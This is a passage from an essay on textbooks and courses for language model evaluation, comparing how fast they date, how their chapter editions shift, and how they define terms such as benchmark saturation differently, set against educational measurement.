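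These courses teach evaluators different habits. Somebody from CS 321M may estimate a judge's reliability before using it but may never have read a customer's complaint. Somebody from a practitioners' course may know many of the ways a product fails but not how to tell whether a change in the failure rate is due to chance. A company that hires both could cover more of the work, as long as each understands the other's results.

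### How quickly the texts date

Lists of benchmarks go out of date fastest. Open Evals' section on benchmarks to know in 2025 already describes many older reasoning tests as too easy or contaminated, and useful only for checking models during training. Truong and Koyejo advise evaluators to retire or extend a benchmark once the top models all score above 95%. They use SWE-bench Verified as an example of a response matrix, and the best models have since scored above 95% on it.

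Hardt's examples from image classification are less likely to become outdated because they are already historical. The advice to read failures before writing checks doesn't depend on any particular model. But as chatbots improve, a team has to read more replies to find the same number of failures. At a failure rate of 14%, 200 replies contain about 28 failures, compared with about two at 1%.

Online texts can keep up with the field, but revisions make them harder to cite. Truong and Koyejo's 2025 edition had ten chapters, beginning with data and covering validity sixth. The 2026 edition has thirteen and begins with validity. In one online version, chapter 7 is called *Discovery* and explains how to find out how many different abilities a set of items measures. In the June 2026 preface, it is listed as chapter 8, "Predictability". If a regulator had told companies to follow "chapter 6" of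 the 2025 edition, the instruction would now refer to a different chapter, so anyone who relies on an online text should name the edition and keep a copy. The UK institute likewise calls its playbook a snapshot and promises to update it.

### What textbooks show about a field's maturity

A textbook shows that somebody believes there is a body of knowledge to teach, but not that others in the field accept it. Educational testing is a useful comparison because Truong and Koyejo borrow many of their methods from it. Educational testing has a shared reference work, *Educational Measurement*, which reached its fifth edition in 2025. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) takes 105 pages to cover reliability alone, mainly through classical test theory, generalizability theory and item response theory.

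Educational testing has therefore not settled on a single theory, but its specialists can look up what each theory assumes before choosing one. Language model evaluation has no equivalent reference to consult, and its texts don't even agree on common terms. Open Evals defines saturation as the point where models pass human performance, but notes that people also use the word more generally for tests that no longer separate models. Truong and Koyejo use the 95% threshold, and Akhtar and colleagues use the gap between the first and fifth models. Suppose people average 70% on a test and the five best models score between 75% and 93%. The test is saturated by the human performance definition but not by the 95% threshold, and probably not by the gap between models if the test has enough questions.

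Some of the variety among textbooks is healthy, because product teams and university laboratories do different work. Medicine likewise has separate textbooks for epidemiologists and surgeons, and this isn't a sign that medicine is immature. But epidemiologists and surgeons use the same definition of a death rate, whereas product teams and laboratories may define the same measure differently.

Truong and Koyejo write that the remaining challenge is "not technical but cultural", because researchers have put speed ahead of rigour. That fits the evidence on simple omissions, such as the lack of statistics in most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed. But their chapter also lists problems that slower, more careful work alone would not solve. Researchers have not agreed on what reasoning means for a model, what counts as an item in an agent's task, or how to judge work that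 exceeds the judge's own ability.
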